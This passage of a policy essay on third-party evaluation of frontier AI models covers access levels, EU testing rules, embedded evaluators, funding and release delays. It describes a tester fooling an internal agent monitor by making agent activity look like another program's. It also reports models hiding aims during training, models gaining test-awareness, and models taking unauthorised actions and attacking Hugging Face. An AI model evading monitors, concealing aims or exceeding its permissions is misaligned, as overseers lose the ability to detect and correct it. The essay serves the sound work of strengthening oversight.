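Evaluators have written their own standard, *AEF-1* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025), through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The standard has no legal force of its own, but SecureBio, which helped write it, has adopted it. METR staff also contributed, according to METR (2025).

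SecureBio's published practices show how an evaluator applies the standard. SecureBio reports which versions of a model it had and for how long, and if it considers the access insufficient, it says so and explains how that affects its judgement of the risk. This reporting takes almost no effort and helps readers, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time with the model. A standard that binds only evaluators gives them a shared reason to ask for more time, but developers can still refuse.

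### Trading access against time

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, so that companies and evaluators can state briefly what an evaluator received.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Basic, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
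| AL2 | AL1, plus further training on chosen data, token probabilities and filter responses | Also evaluation methods and run settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus a full view of the model's internals | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

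Even the lowest level includes the full 20 days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more time than that, and no case in which outsiders had tested a closed model with a full view of its internals. They think developers could provide AL2 now. They based the levels on public information, so some companies may privately give more.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the model complies with a harmful request. A tester who can see the probability of each possible word can read a 0.05% chance of compliance directly, whereas one who sees only the answers needs about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once. Real refusals are rarely that simple, but token probabilities let evaluators get precise results from fewer samples. Access to extra documents, however,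 is of little use to a team with no time to read them. More time doesn't always make up for limited access either, because some hidden behaviours are very hard to find through queries alone.

### The EU's power to run its own evaluations

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, also known as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets detailed rules for the European Commission's own testing of models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026.

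When the Commission requests access to a model, it sets the developer a deadline. It can also specify a minimum speed and throughput, which would prevent the low rate limits that evaluators described to Axios. The access may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can use. To keep the developer from watching the tests, the Commission can make it turn off logging. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft rules because evaluators cannot detect some systemic risks through queries alone.

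The Commission can appoint outside experts for these evaluations, and the developer may object but doesn't choose them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared owners, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These rules address the fear of offending a client, but the contract check may count against the most experienced evaluators, who have usually worked with several developers.

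The rules for these evaluations set no minimum testing time. They also apply only when the Commission decides to evaluate a particular model, so they don't help an evaluator who has three days before an ordinary launch.

### Testing outside the release schedule

Evaluators face less deadline pressure when their work isn't tied to a model launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) took this approach, covering several companies and their internal models together. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their own use of AI and how they monitor it. METR says companies have also given it model access and tokens, so its testing still depends on them.

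One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found that changing a single software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from another program, so the monitor skipped it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. An outsider who could only query a model before its launch would have been very unlikely to find it. Because this was a single visit with no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the result came from the longer time and how much from the access.

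*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such visits permanent and having the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. US regulators already do something similar, for instance by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. A permanent team would also save setup time. If a developer released four models a year and each evaluation took three days to set up, a team that set up only once would gain nine days for searching.

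Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to hosting a review team and giving it ongoing access, desks and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. The main danger is that evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years come to share the staff's outlook. Having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings could reduce this danger.

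Evaluators could also test a model while the developer is still training it. One reason is Marius Hobbhahn's argument that public release is no longer the main barrier to harm. His organisation, Apollo Research, adds that a model may start to pursue hidden aims partway through training and then learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, so that a test of the finished version finds nothing. OpenAI's o3 showed signs of a related change during one stage of its training, when the rate at which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

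Testing a model during training need not delay its release. At first, a developer could run tests that evaluators supply, which would expose few of the developer's secrets but require the evaluators to trust the results it reports. Testing during training can't replace a final check of the safeguards, because the developer may not have built them yet.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google's, let the developer decide when to use outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy provides for external tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy at only 25% on the criterion of having third parties repeat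 its evaluations, because the company promised to work with them only if it considered this necessary.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may face legal threats and loss of access. Some have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise that developers won't punish good-faith testing.

In the Gujarat trial, a package that included assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks cut false reports by about 80%. Different AI evaluation schemes use parts of this package, but none described here combines them.

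An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members and providing the first money. Charities now fill part of the funding gap, but their support is unpredictable and insufficient, according to the article. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client for income, and it could pay for expensive tests before a model is ready. But if the developers' own association ran the fund, evaluators might still hesitate to offend the industry. Someone outside the industry would have to choose the evaluators, as the Commission does for its own tests.

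Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. That creates steady demand for auditors, but the developer still selects and pays them, as the factories did under the old system in Gujarat.

SecureBio tries to protect its independence through its contracts. It takes money from some companies to cover costs, discloses which ones, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but not unfavourable findings. These terms stop a developer from buying a particular result, though the developer can still decline to hire SecureBio again.

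*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits, graded on four assurance levels. According to the security firm RockCyber's summary, the first level should be the baseline for leading developers and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced, while the top two are not yet feasible. Today's outside assessments fall short of those in other industries mainly because assessors lack independent access to non-public information. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* includes independence, access to information and continuous monitoring among its eight principles.

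Repeat checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy, if the checker reviews the first team's work instead of searching for new flaws. Suppose the team in the invented engagement closed five of its forty leads without investigating them. A checker who chose eight leads at random and read their logs would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. Reviewing eight leads takes far less time than running a second evaluation, and the team would not know which ones the checker would pick.

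### Who can delay a release

Scheduling more time for testing helps little if nobody can delay the launch when testing runs late. Companies that sign the EU code must decide before release that a model's risks are acceptable, but they make that decision themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a body above the managers responsible for the launch, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

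The Commission can go further and keep a model off the EU market as an urgent interim measure. To do so, it needs evidence of a likely breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An evaluator's complaint about a short testing period would probably not be enough.

A developer could make small delays routine by planning some spare days before each launch. The testing window would begin only when the evaluators' access worked, and the launch would move back a day for each day of testing they lost, so they wouldn't have to argue for each extension. In the hypothetical engagement, credentials that arrived two days late would delay the release by two days instead of cutting the search from six days to four. If the developer launched without the extension, its report could list the tests the evaluators dropped.

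In 2026, developers made larger sacrifice decisions, in Woods's sense of giving up output to reduce risk, but they delayed training rather than releases. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August amid concerns about AI agents attacking other systems. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during an AISI cybersecurity test. OpenAI said its models' attack on Hugging Face had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

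OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

None of these delays was a response to a short testing window. They show that developers can accept weeks of delay when their own leaders think the reason is good enough, but not that developers would do so because an outside evaluator asked.

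The November delay may also have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of only two to three days, perhaps partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. The estimate doesn't measure whether six weeks of extra work made the next model safer, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

### Costs and objections

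Developers object first to the expense. At the hypothetical day rate of $4,000, ten more days of testing cost $40,000, which is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. Analysis can cost much more. METR and the research group Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six. Their work covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI models that helped them used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

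Giving evaluators more time without more money may leave them with days they can't use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, warns that outside evaluators often have limited resources. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice, and it doesn't cover red-teaming.

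Security concerns justify controlling evaluators' access more than they justify shortening it. Developers fear leaks, and an evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Evaluators can probably learn most of that knowledge in the first few days, so cutting access from 20 days to five removes much less than three quarters of the risk. Company-managed laptops, on-site work and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor address the risk more directly. A Google-supported report by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, recommends shared access tiers and security controls.

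Evaluators also need to keep their test prompts secret, because a developer that sees the prompts could train on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see. Hardware checks and hidden sections of code protected each side's information, though the arrangement still relied on Google at some points.

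The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Suppose a team has 200 working days a year, enough for twenty 10-day engagements or ten 20-day ones, and each model has one uncommon flaw and one rare flaw like those in the earlier examples. The short engagements would find about 20 uncommon flaws and eight rare ones, while the long engagements would find about ten and seven. Longer engagements find more only when flaws occur at well below the 0.05% rate. While qualified evaluators are scarce, a 20-day minimum for every model could therefore reduce the number of flaws they find. Long engagements make more sense for the models that could do the most damage, where a very rare flaw matters, and minor updates can get less time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* predicts that the supply of evaluators will grow with demand, but in the meantime its proposal would draw staff away from testing before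 release.

Some developers fear falling behind rivals that don't wait. An analysis from Fudan University relays the argument that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in different countries, including the United States and China, to act under the same conditions. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to two more weeks of testing, particularly if part of the work happens during training. A rule that applies to everyone selling in the EU would also put each company at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise it made alone.

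Finally, work may expand to fill the time available. Software testers with a time limit found more defects per hour than those without one, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that open-ended reviews can continue after they stop being useful. It suggests agreeing in advance on what would complete the review, and setting a maximum length in case the review doesn't reach that point. A minimum window needn't cause the same problem, because it guarantees evaluators 20 days of access to the model without requiring them to use every day. The opposite risk, that evaluators stop too early, is greater under a fixed price, because a contractor with 20 days of access still earns more by leaving after six.
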